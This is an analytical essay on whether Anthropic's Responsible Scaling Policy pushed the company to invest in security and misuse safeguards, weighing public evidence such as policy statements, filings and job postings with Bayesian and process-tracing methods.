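# Public indicators of security and safeguard investment at frontier AI developers

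## What safety frameworks are said to have changed inside AI companies

A safety framework is a public policy in which an AI developer sets out what protections a model needs if it has certain abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar documents within months. The companies write these policies themselves and can revise them, as Anthropic has done several times, most drastically in February 2026.

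The stated purpose of a safety framework is to keep protections ahead of abilities. Anthropic also claims that having its own framework changed where the company put its effort, so that people built defences they would otherwise have built later, less thoroughly or not at all. This is usually called a forcing function. The claim matters because, if true, it means a voluntary document can redirect staff and money inside a company that is racing its rivals. Outsiders cannot see the budgets and meetings that would settle whether it is true. They can see by-products, such as job adverts, security certificates, breaches and release dates, but how much evidence these provide depends on exactly what the claim is.

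### How an if-then requirement works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) contains a useful worked example. METR, a non-profit that went by the name ARC Evals at the time, tests models for dangerous abilities. Suppose its kind of test shows that a model could walk an amateur through making a biological weapon. The developer then needs two things in place. Users must be unable to get that help out of the model, whether because the model refuses or because monitoring and usage restrictions stop them. And the company's information security must be good enough that nobody can steal the model and run it without those restrictions. A developer that lacks the protection against misuse keeps the model out of use, even by its own staff. A developer that lacks the protection against theft locks up the model weights as well as it can, and builds no further models of that kind until its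 security has caught up. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them can run it.)

Security here means protecting a developer's systems, above all the model weights, from theft or tampering. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a deployed model to do serious harm. Either can fail while the other works. If a company has strong filters but poor security, a thief can steal the weights and run the model without the filters.

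Anthropic (2023) applied the idea by defining AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It put its models of the day at ASL-2, which meant securing them against opportunistic thieves and training them to refuse harmful requests. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what a person could do with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act autonomously. Before training such a model, Anthropic promised to have security that would probably defeat any non-state attacker and would make theft expensive even for a state. It would deploy the model only if experts attacking the safeguards failed to extract seriously dangerous help. It would pause if its models' abilities outran its protections. Anthropic predicted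 that these commitments would be "difficult, binding constraints" requiring real investment and planning, and it meant to use the levels partly to steer its security spending, so the forcing-function idea was part of the policy from the start.

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, with the launch of Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block a narrow band of weapons-related material. Anthropic also counted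 more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that a second person approve access to the model's weights.

Anthropic had narrowed the standard slightly before that launch. Under version 2.2 of the RSP, then in force, ASL-3 security no longer covered state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning staff who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

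### What Anthropic has claimed, and when

In May 2024, eight months after adopting its RSP, Anthropic wrote that the policy had given structure to discussions of project timelines, headcount and trade-offs, and had helped it identify questions and projects that might otherwise have come up later or not at all. Its security team had found the policy's targets especially useful for deciding what to do first and for motivating the changes. These are modest claims, mostly about priorities and attention. Anthropic also expected the share of staff in security-related work, then around 8%, to grow as its models became more valuable to attackers, which is a reason for security hiring that would exist without the RSP.

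The fuller statement came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0. It described the theory behind the original policy as having four parts:

- Inside the company, the RSP would make important safeguards a requirement for training and launching models, and so speed up work on them.
- Other developers would copy the policy and compete to improve on it, and their common practice might turn into industry standards or law.
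- When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade companies and governments that the risk was real.
- By the time models reached the highest levels, governments would be ready to help with protections that no company could manage alone.

Anthropic judged that its RSP had worked internally. It said the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", such as the classifiers it developed to comply with ASL-3. It also counted the spread of frameworks to rivals, and into law in California, New York and the EU, as a success. It judged that the hope of building consensus had mostly failed, because models had reached a point where tests could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, and that governments had moved slowly.

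Anthropic uses "safeguards" in that announcement to mean protection against both misuse and theft, but its only detailed example concerns misuse. Anthropic says little more about security than that ASL-3 as a whole proved feasible at reasonable cost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the company closely and criticised the new policy at length, reviewed the same list of successes and changed "stronger safeguards" to "modestly stronger safeguards".

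### Karnofsky's grades

Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) appeared on the same day as the announcement. Karnofsky had worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025, mainly on the RSP, and led the work on the new version. He wrote in his own name, and his account is more useful than the company's because he rates the policy higher for some purposes than for others.

Karnofsky gives his highest rating to resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. He calls this a partial success, but he firmly believes that, for a few dangerous uses, Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak than it would have without "something very much like the RSP". Researchers prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, the technique behind the ASL-3 filters, largely because of pressure from the policy. Anthropic also had to build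 the filters into its production systems, keep their running costs low, update those systems as the filters changed, answer customers whose innocent requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that offer Claude on other platforms to run the same filters. These tasks fall to departments with different bosses and different ideas about what is dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a common goal, only some people would have cared about the work, and the protection would have been weak.

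He is also "pretty uncertain" whether the result was worth the energy. Some readers doubted the result itself. One commenter on the post estimated that jailbreaking any current model takes about ten hours of work, a trivial delay for someone serious about building a weapon. Others objected that the commenter's example involved a chemical weapon, which the classifiers did not cover at the time. A person involved in that attack added that a later method had worked on biology after about 40 hours, and that a patch followed their report. These figures bear on how good the safeguards are, but they hardly affect the claim that the policy improved them, since even a mediocre defence can be better than the one Anthropic would have built without the policy.

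Karnofsky writes that the RSP "galvanized a concerted effort" on security at Anthropic, which built up its security capacity faster, concentrated more on protecting weights, and put more work into limiting how much data can leave its systems. He thinks the extra capacity was good but is unsure about the other two changes, because stopping the strongest attackers from stealing the weights is extremely hard, and the attention it got may have come at the expense of dull, general improvements that help against many kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought it meant that a technically skilled employee with authorised access could not steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets it even without the data limits, in which case the policy's best-known security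 measure went beyond what the policy required.

Karnofsky gives the framework a poor mark for ASL-4 and above. People generally took those levels to require security against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that security in time without stopping development, or nearly stopping it, possibly for years. The urgency that had driven work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to succeed, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not take effect soon. Meanwhile, there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities, because the opposite finding would have obliged Anthropic to pause. Karnofsky felt this pressure, though he does not think the company made an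 unreasonable decision.

He concludes that a target works as a forcing function only if it is ambitious, achievable and still worth meeting when the time comes. The jailbreak goal was ambitious and turned out to be achievable. The ASL-3 security goal was easy to meet on one interpretation and unachievable on another. The ASL-4 goals were far from achievable, so they made people anxious more than they prompted work.

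### Embarrassment as the penalty

Karnofsky says a safety policy can change what people do, even though the company can rewrite it, because it creates common knowledge. Once leadership has publicly declared a goal, everyone in the company knows that it is a goal and that their colleagues know it too. A person whose decision would endanger the goal meets resistance, and perhaps an escalation to somebody senior. Missing the goal would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. For example, after Anthropic published a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, when people proposed loosening a filter, somebody would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

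On this view, the promise to pause accounted for little of the policy's effect, and Anthropic could drop it without losing much. Version 3.0 is roughly based on that assumption. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026), Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. Public but non-binding goals, listed in a document called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, now provided the motivation instead. Anthropic marked one of them complete in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), about three months ahead of its target date. Mowshowitz, in a second post, called the new RSP "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

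Fear of a pause weighed heavily on the assessment of models near ASL-4, which is odd if embarrassment was the main incentive and the pause was mostly theoretical. Perhaps the threat of a pause was too remote to motivate engineers but close enough to worry the people who would have had to announce the finding. Karnofsky leaves open whether the Roadmap will push as hard as the old policy did. A company can also pause without a binding promise. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

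### Who makes the claim, and who does not

Anthropic benefits if people believe that its framework worked, because its reputation for being careful is part of its appeal. The claim also helped it justify a policy change in February 2026, when it was replacing commitments with goals. It defended the goals as the kind of forcing function that, it said, had already succeeded under the old policy.

Karnofsky has a stake in the idea, which he helped METR develop and pitch in 2023, and he had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. His grades fit the case for the rewrite fairly well, because they are good where the target was reachable and bad where it was not. He also began advising Anthropic on the RSP only about a year after the company adopted it, so he is less reliable on the first year than on what followed. However, he accepts some of the blame for the emphasis on weight security,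 and he admits doubts about the value of his own best example, which someone who only wanted to sell the policy would have left out.

Only Anthropic seems to claim that its framework made it pay for security or safeguards it would otherwise have delayed or skipped. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks too, but none appears to have said this publicly. Anthropic does say that its RSP encouraged rivals to adopt similar policies, and that some have since built similar bioweapon classifiers. That would be influence between companies, which doesn't show that a rival's own framework forced it to do anything. A rival might copy a classifier because it works or because a government asked.

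Karnofsky thinks a framework's commitments work mainly through employees who take them seriously. In a company that adopted a framework for appearances, he thinks, the commitments do little and the company drops them as soon as they become burdensome. This is plausible, but it makes it harder to test whether frameworks change what companies do, because a company full of such employees is also the most likely to have done the same work without a framework.

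### Three claims in one

The forcing-function claim has three parts, each of which can be true even if the next is false: investment in security and safeguards rose, the extra investment went into what the framework called for, and this would not have happened without the framework.

The claim that investment rose is the easiest to believe but the least informative, because Anthropic grew quickly over these years, and a growing company with valuable secrets hires security staff whatever its policies are.

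Where the investment went is more telling. The RSP put protecting model weights ahead of general security, and preventing jailbreaks on weapons topics ahead of fixing what customers complain about, which is unusual for a software company. Spending that followed those priorities would look different from spending driven by customer demand or ordinary good practice, and Karnofsky's worry about neglected routine security suggests that some of it did follow them. But Anthropic writes the policy and can edit it, and a match between spending and policy is weaker evidence if the policy has moved towards the spending. Anthropic narrowed ASL-3 security before activating it, and its *Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August the company had updated two more thresholds, for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

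Claims about a framework's effects depend on what would have happened without it, and the statements differ in how much they assert about this. In May 2024 Anthropic said that some projects might have come up later or never. In February 2026 it said that the RSP gave it an incentive. Only Karnofsky says outright that a result would not exist without the framework, and he says it about jailbreaks, not security. Even then, he compares the RSP with having nothing "very much like the RSP", so a private target with the same backing from leadership might have done as well. In the discussion under his post, one participant responded to a critic's claim that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 revolved around the RSP. The participant said that the policy had given much of that work an organising framework, but that this didn't mean the work would have made no sense without it.

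## How public evidence can bear on a claim about causes

Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built in 2024 and 2025 without its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outsiders see only the traces that the work leaves in public, and traces that fit the claim that a framework drove the work are easy to find. A security certificate, for example, fits that claim, but it fits equally well with the explanation that customers wanted one. A trace favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first.

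### Likelihood ratios

The likelihood ratio is the probability of a trace if the claim is true, divided by its probability if a rival explanation is true. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to work out how far somebody should change their mind:

odds after seeing the trace = odds before × likelihood ratio

The two examples below use invented numbers. In both, the reader starts out thinking it 50% likely that the framework drove the investment.

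Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a company's framework drove its security investment, and then learns that the company has a general security certificate, which business customers expect from any software supplier. The probability of having one might be 0.95 if the framework drove the investment and 0.90 if it didn't. The ratio is about 1.06, so the reader's confidence rises only to about 51%. Now suppose the evidence is instead a control that is specified in the framework but not in any law, contract or common standard. If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.15, the ratio is 4, and confidence rises from 50% to 80%. The control is less likely than the certificate under both explanations, but only the ratio affects how much confidence should change.

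A missing trace is also evidence. The probability that the company would have no certificate is 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.10 if it is false, so finding none would lower belief in the claim to about 33%. For a missing special control, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.85, and belief would fall to 32%. The certificate therefore barely supports the claim, but its absence would weaken the claim about as much as the absence of the control.

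The 80% figure depends on the starting point, since someone who started at 20% would reach only 50%. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggest that researchers can report the ratio and let readers supply their own starting odds. They also measure evidence in decibels, like sound, with a ratio of 10 equal to 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 equal to 30. They would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels. The special control comes to about 6, which they describe as noticeable but well short of decisive. The certificate comes to about a quarter of a decibel, which is less than anyone can reliably judge.

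All such numbers are guesses, and Fairfield and Charman admit that choosing them involves a good deal of arbitrariness. The argument for using them is that people who draw conclusions from a single case already make these judgements without stating them. In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of the pair's later book, Bennett (2022) reports a colleague's remark to this effect. Writing the numbers down lets a reader who thinks 0.15 is too low for the special control say so and explain why.

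The rival explanation also has to be specific. "The framework didn't cause it" covers too many possibilities for anyone to estimate how likely a piece of evidence would be if it were true. Fairfield and Charman give the example of a murder suspect's glove found at the scene of the crime. The glove is strong evidence against the suspect if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it. Similarly, Anthropic's limits on how much data can leave its systems are evidence against customer demand as the cause, because few customers would think to ask for them. They are much weaker evidence against fear of spies as the cause, because a company afraid of losing its model weights would want the limits regardless of its policy.

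### Traces with a common source

Multiplying the ratios is only right if each trace is still as informative once the earlier ones are known. In that case, three traces with a ratio of 4 each would give a combined ratio of 64 and raise belief from 50% to over 98%.

A company may publish a report describing a new control, which a newspaper then covers and a job advert borrows a paragraph from. Given the report, the article and the advert are about equally likely whether or not the framework led to the control, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1 and belief should stay near 80%. Fairfield and Charman's rule is to judge each new piece of evidence as if one already knew all the pieces counted so far. This can be difficult, because whether two pieces are linked can depend on which explanation is assumed. Using different kinds of source doesn't remove the problem. An interview and a newspaper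 article may not be independent, for example, because the interviewee may have read the article.

This matters a great deal here, because most of what outsiders know about Anthropic's security began with Anthropic.

The evidence in testimony is that a particular source made a claim, which doesn't establish that the claim is true. Fairfield and Charman imagine a president's adviser who credits a speech with getting a pension reform through congress. If the real cause was bribery, the adviser would have good reason to tell the same story, so the story does little to rule bribery out. Similarly, when Anthropic credits its own policy, the weight of that statement depends on how likely Anthropic would be to make it if the policy had made no difference.

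### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists often have to explain something that happened only once, such as the passing of a law or a decision not to use nuclear weapons. One method is process tracing, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines as the systematic examination of "diagnostic" evidence. Researchers describe the steps that led to an event and look for details that would be there if one explanation were true but not if another were.

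A hoop test checks for a trace that is almost certain to exist if the claim is true, so failing to find it eliminates the claim, while finding it weakens rival claims only somewhat. A smoking-gun test checks for a trace that is almost impossible if the claim is false, so finding it strongly supports the claim, while failing to find it weakens the claim only a little. Collier calls weaker clues, which are not decisive on their own, straws in the wind. He also allows for tests that confirm one explanation and eliminate all the others, but these are rare.

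The order of events provides a hoop test for the forcing-function claim. If Anthropic had already staffed and funded its classifier project before anyone there drafted a requirement to resist jailbreaks, the requirement can't have started the project. Outsiders couldn't rely on the policy's publication date for this test, because employees may know what a policy will require months before it comes out. Passing the test would do little to support the claim, because many other things happened to Anthropic after September 2023.

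A smoking gun would be something like a planning document, released in a lawsuit, showing that managers had postponed a security project by a year and then brought it back because the RSP would otherwise block a launch. Such a document would be very unlikely to exist if the policy made no difference. Nobody has published one, but that is only weak evidence against the claim because companies rarely publish such documents.

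Fairfield and Charman think these categories are unnecessary, since evidence always comes in degrees. They point to a textbook illustration of a smoking gun in which the ratio is only 4, the same as for the invented control above. Collier also warns against taking the categories rigidly. He uses a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If the knife is extraordinary, it proves that he meant to harm the horse, but if it is merely unusual, it only suggests this. An outsider who finds an odd-looking security control faces the same difficulty, because how odd it is depends on what other companies do, and most outsiders know little about that.

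### The rival explanations

At least six other causes could have produced more security and stronger safeguards at an AI developer.

| Cause | Traces it would leave |
|---|---|
| Enterprise customers | Standard certificates, privacy features and access controls, timed to large contracts or to sales in regulated industries |
| Attackers | Protection of model weights and checks on insiders, growing as the models become more valuable, whatever the policy requires |
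| Incidents | A burst of work just after a breach or a case of misuse, aimed at the method the attacker used |
| Laws | Similar documents and controls at several developers at about the same time, close to legal deadlines |
| Insurers and investors | Controls that appear on standard questionnaires, and formal risk disclosures, shortly before a policy renewal, a funding round or a share sale |
| General growth | Security staff and spending that rise roughly in step with the rest of the company, without any particular focus |

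Most of these pressures clearly exist at Anthropic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Such customers can influence a security team's priorities even without a safety framework. Revenue also grew twelvefold that year, to almost $4.6 billion, so security spending very likely rose too.

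Anthropic filed publicly to sell shares in October 2026, and its filing describes several of the other pressures. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions state-backed hackers, disloyal insiders and job applicants using false identities. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* mentions fast-changing AI laws and a September 2025 incident in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets and broke into a few of them. That incident came four months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, so it can't explain the earlier work, though it might explain some of the later work. The filing also contains a commercial argument for safeguards in general. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious accident at any AI developer could hurt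 its business by bringing public backlash and sweeping regulation.

None of this shows where the money went, because a filing can list a risk that no one has spent money on. Companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, an expert on share offerings told CBS News. The filing makes the rival explanations plausible, but it doesn't show that they applied in 2024 and early 2025, when Anthropic was preparing ASL-3.

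Among the other possible causes of security spending, the threat of attack is the hardest to separate from the framework. Anthropic wrote the RSP partly because it expected people to try to steal its models, and it could have built its security team for the same reason. In that case, spending would follow the policy closely even if the policy had no effect.

The causes can also work together. In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. Fairfield and Charman treat each possible mixture as a separate hypothesis, such as "mostly the framework", "both about equally" and "mostly customers". A forcing function's effect depends mainly on what the other causes would have achieved alone, and by when. If customers would have got the same control built by the same date, the framework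 added nothing, even if the engineers talked about it every day. If customers would have got it built a year later, the framework brought it forward by a year, which is the kind of effect Anthropic says the framework had.

Controls required by one framework and nothing else would be the best evidence, but there may be few of them. In July 2026 Anthropic said there was "considerable overlap" in what the voluntary frameworks it follows require on safety and security. If a control satisfies several frameworks, its presence doesn't show which one led the company to adopt it.

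### What a trace measures, and what it costs

Some public evidence shows inputs, meaning staff and money. Other evidence shows outputs, such as controls, filters and published reports. Outcomes are the attacks that the defences resist. A developer can have plenty of one and little of the next, since new staff may work on something else and a control may not stop anyone. The argument over whether a determined attacker needs more than a few hours to get past Anthropic's filters is about an outcome, while the filters themselves are an output.

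For questions about causes, outputs are usually the most useful evidence. A security engineer's salary looks much the same whatever the reason for hiring them, but an outsider can compare the scope of a filter that blocks only weapons-related material with the text of a policy. Outcomes matter most to people who aren't asking about causes, but they are hard to observe and provide little evidence about motives. A year without a known theft could mean that the defences held, that nobody serious tried, or that somebody succeeded without being caught. Even when a security measure does prevent theft, it works equally well whether a customer or a framework required it.

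Traces also differ in what they cost the company. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, starts from the old problem that people can't credibly reveal what they privately know if others can see that they would gain by misrepresenting it. A developer that says it takes security seriously is in this position, because a careless developer would say the same. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea of costly signals to AI. These are statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or financial price if it fails to follow through. CSET describes four ways in which the price can arise:

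- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, as Anthropic did with its RSP.
- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, like the cost of building a large testing facility.
- Installment costs come later and keep coming. Running filters on a model's traffic is a good example, since the company pays for the computing and also annoys customers whose innocent requests it blocks.
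- Reducible costs come up front, but the company can recover some of them over time, as it might with a model whose workings are easier to interpret.

A high cost is good evidence that a company is serious about a safeguard, but weaker evidence of its reasons. If a filter loses sales, pleasing customers is probably not the reason for it, but fear of a lawsuit or a disaster could be. CSET cautions that commercial firms may think about these costs differently from governments, so what looks expensive to an outsider might be trivial to a company with billions in revenue.

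### When the company knows that people are looking

A trace becomes less informative once the company learns that outsiders are counting it. If journalists and campaigners start giving developers credit for the control in the earlier example, with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.15, even a developer that doesn't care about its framework has a reason to build the control, or at least to describe something it already has in the right words. If this raises the second probability to 0.45, the ratio drops from 4 to about 1.3, and finding the control moves belief from 50% to only 57%.

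In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky warns that people implementing a safety measure they think is unreasonable may satisfy its letter and ignore its spirit. He calls this "goodharting", after the principle that a metric stops being a good metric when it becomes a target. He also thinks that once committed employees at one company have done something good, other companies will race to match its "visible aspects". He wants this race, and it may well make AI safer. But outsiders use those visible aspects as evidence, so the more successful the race is, the less they can tell from the evidence about who was sincere.

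The intended audience also affects what a company says. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the share filing that Anthropic was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Eight months earlier, when it announced its new RSP, Anthropic had told a different audience that the old one had led it to build stronger safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, but neither should be treated as a neutral record. Traces that a company left before anyone was paying attention, or while it was busy with something else, are better evidence.

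### What Karnofsky's account predicts

Karnofsky's description of how the RSP worked inside Anthropic is specific enough for outsiders to test. If he is right, security and safeguard work should increase before ASL-3, focus on the measures the policy required, and decline afterwards.

The bunching should come in the months before the ASL-3 launch in May 2025. A steady rise through 2024 and 2025, in line with the company's overall growth, would count against his claim. Equally large bursts before launches that raised no question of a new safety level would also count against it, since companies tend to rush before any big launch.

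If Karnofsky is right that the Responsible Scaling Policy shifted Anthropic's priorities, weight protection and weapons filters should have grown faster than the routine security work he fears the company neglected. It would count against him if routine security grew just as fast, or if developers whose frameworks required less built the same things at the same time. Because Anthropic keeps editing the policy, the fair comparison is with the version that existed when the work began. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists among its revisions one dated 14 May 2025, and by July 2026 the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

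If Karnofsky is right, security work should have slowed between May 2025 and February 2026, when the next targets were the ASL-4 ones he thought out of reach. Outsiders would be most likely to see the slowdown in new projects and job openings, since a company doesn't dismiss its security staff when a deadline passes. If work on security against state attackers continued at the same pace, that would be only weak evidence against him, because the September 2025 attack gave Anthropic another reason to keep going. A slowdown wouldn't prove much either, since work also tails off when a project is finished.

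A further problem with all three predictions is that Karnofsky already knew how things had gone when he wrote his account in February 2026, and he would naturally have given an explanation that fitted. Fairer tests would use evidence he probably never looked at, such as counts of old job adverts, or later events, which he couldn't have known about. If public goals motivate people as he thinks they do, work should have picked up again after February 2026 around the dated goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. But this test is imperfect, because Anthropic chose those goals itself and knows that people are checking whether it meets them.

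## Job postings, security headcount and budgets

If Karnofsky's account is right, there was a burst of work before May 2025 and a lull after it. Old job postings are the obvious place to check, because archived copies are dated and whoever wrote a posting in 2024 was probably only trying to fill a vacancy. Headcounts and spending figures would be more direct evidence, but Anthropic seems to have published only one figure for its security staff and none for what it spends on them.

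### Building a series from old postings

A careers page lists only current openings. To find out which roles a company advertised in 2024, a researcher needs dated copies of the page, which the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps for much of the web. The researcher picks copies at regular intervals, lists the roles in each, removes duplicates, and counts the roles by category, such as research, sales and security.

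The archive saves pages irregularly, and its copy of a page that loads the job list from another site may be empty. Anthropic's *Head of Security Risk*, a posting for someone to run the company's security risk programme, has no closing date, so it could stay up for months, and it covers both San Francisco and New York, so a careless count could include it twice. Monthly copies also give more weight to roles that are slow to fill, since a role that takes six months to fill appears in six of them. Anthropic asks for at least 15 years' experience for the security risk job, and such people are hard to find, so a series built from monthly copies would probably exaggerate security's share of the company's hiring. Counting each posting only in the month when it first appeared avoids this.

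The researcher also has to choose between counting security openings and measuring their share of all openings. At a fast-growing company, the count will rise almost regardless of how much managers care about security. The share adjusts for growth, but it also depends on hiring in every other department. Suppose a company has 300 openings, 15 of them in security, and a year later has 600, 24 of them in security. Security openings have risen by 60%, while their share has fallen from 5% to 4%. If most of the new openings are in sales, the falling share is poor evidence that managers care less about security, and a comparison with other engineering jobs would be fairer.

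### What the published counts contain

Denain and Hutcheson (2026) categorized the roles open at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, published in March 2026 by the research institute Epoch AI. Within a year, go-to-market roles, meaning sales and related work, had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the growth was in technical staff who help customers use the models, whose share rose from 5% to 11% at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

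Denain and Hutcheson caution that postings show the roles a company is trying to fill, which may differ considerably from its current staff. Twenty openings could belong to a large team that is growing or to a team that doesn't exist yet, and one posting might lead to ten hires or none. Denain and Hutcheson don't explain how they obtained the previous year's figures and give no figure for security.

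The rise in sales roles at Anthropic would have reduced security's share of openings even if the company had not lost interest in security. Roles outside go-to-market fell from 83% of openings to 69%, so a category that remained a constant fraction of those roles would have lost about a sixth of its share of all openings. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development made up 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all. Seven postings would then move a category by one percentage point, and a single manager hiring for a new team could post that many.

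Epoch's year of postings, from about March 2025 to March 2026, also falls mostly after the ASL-3 launch, when Karnofsky's account predicts a lull. Separating out the security jobs in those postings could test this, although a full test would also need postings from the months before March 2025, when the burst should have happened.

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter article about Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, has a security category, but it also includes AI safety staff and the trust-and-safety teams who deal with abusive users. Alignment researchers count as research. A rise in the category therefore would not necessarily mean more security hiring. The article's analysis of careers pages, done with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, put go-to-market roles at around 40% of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI. For OpenAI, that is about 12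 points above Epoch's figure, a bigger gap than the 10-point rise Epoch found over a whole year. The two counts may come from different months or define sales differently. Either way, using one count for the first year and the other for the second could produce a trend that never happened.

Security is much more prominent on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers it thinks will do a lot of good. Between March 2023 and March 2026, the board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security, each tagged with its one to three most important skills. Six AI developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek) accounted for 645 of them. Of those, 314 (49%) were tagged for information security, compared with 39% for software engineering and 37% for research.

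80,000 Hours lists only jobs that it thinks could have a large impact, which leaves out an ordinary sales job at Anthropic, for example. The 49% figure therefore does not mean that half of the hiring at AI companies is for security. It depends on the editors' choices as much as the companies' needs, and it would rise if the editors came to think that security mattered more. A board like this is better for finding individual roles and seeing what they involve. For example, 129 of the 314 security postings also had the software engineering tag and 52 had the research tag, so many of these jobs are for people who build things.

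The board also allows a rough comparison between employers, because the same editors choose postings from all of them. Anthropic had 253 postings, of which 45.5%, or about 115, had the security tag. That leaves about 199 of the other five companies' 392 postings, or 51%. Anthropic's slightly lower share is not what one would expect if its framework had shifted hiring towards security much more than its rivals' frameworks did. But the editors may have listed a wider range of Anthropic's jobs because they think well of the company, which would lower its security share. The figures also combine three years, so they can't show whether security postings were concentrated before May 2025, though the editors' own records could if sorted by date.

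### Postings that give a reason

The wording of a posting can be better evidence than any of these counts that a framework influenced hiring. A growing company is about equally likely to advertise for its tenth security engineer whether or not it has a framework. It is much less likely to tell applicants that they will restrict access to model weights because ASL-3 requires it, unless somebody used the policy to argue for the job.

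Some roles at Anthropic exist because of the RSP. In May 2024 the company was building a Responsible Scaling Team to coordinate the work the policy required, and had published a job description for it. It also wanted to hire a risk manager to develop independent checks on whether it was carrying out the policy as intended. These jobs are weak evidence that the RSP changed anything else, because the company would need people to administer the policy even if nobody followed it. A posting for an engineer or a researcher would be stronger evidence if it named a specific ASL-3 requirement and appeared well before the deadline.

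A paragraph about safety in a job posting needs careful interpretation. It is easy to add, and Anthropic has good reason to add one because it wants applicants who believe in its mission. Fifty postings with the same paragraph count as one piece of evidence.

The security risk posting, by contrast, cites outside rules and standards but not the RSP. The person hired will manage four to six risk engineers, and Anthropic wants their work to align with "regulatory obligations (SOC 2, ISO 27001, HIPAA, EU AI Act, FedRAMP)". SOC 2 and ISO 27001 are general security standards that business customers often want their suppliers to meet. HIPAA is an American law on health data, and FedRAMP is the approval process for selling cloud services to the US government. Everything on the list except the EU AI Act relates to selling to a particular kind of customer.

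The posting's list of regulations includes SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which aren't laws, so the RSP could belong there too. But the job also covers new AI risks for which no established framework exists, and Anthropic would like applicants who know about attacks on models and their training data. The posting fits a company that is trying to satisfy its customers and is also worried about attackers. The RSP could still play a large role elsewhere in the security team, since a risk manager's work is closer to compliance than that of an engineer who protects weights.

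A team's name doesn't show why a company is hiring for it. One newsletter found that Anthropic had more safety openings than OpenAI or DeepMind, including machine-learning engineers for a team called Safeguards. One would expect that team to grow if the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had pushed Anthropic to build weapons filters. However, the newsletter interpreted the hiring as a commercial strategy, in which safety would help sell Claude in regulated industries.

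Anthropic has another commercial reason to look for misuse. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, the company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service. These probably include rival developers that train their own models on Claude's answers. An engineer hired to catch them might have the same job title as one hired to stop bioweapons misuse, and use many of the same methods.

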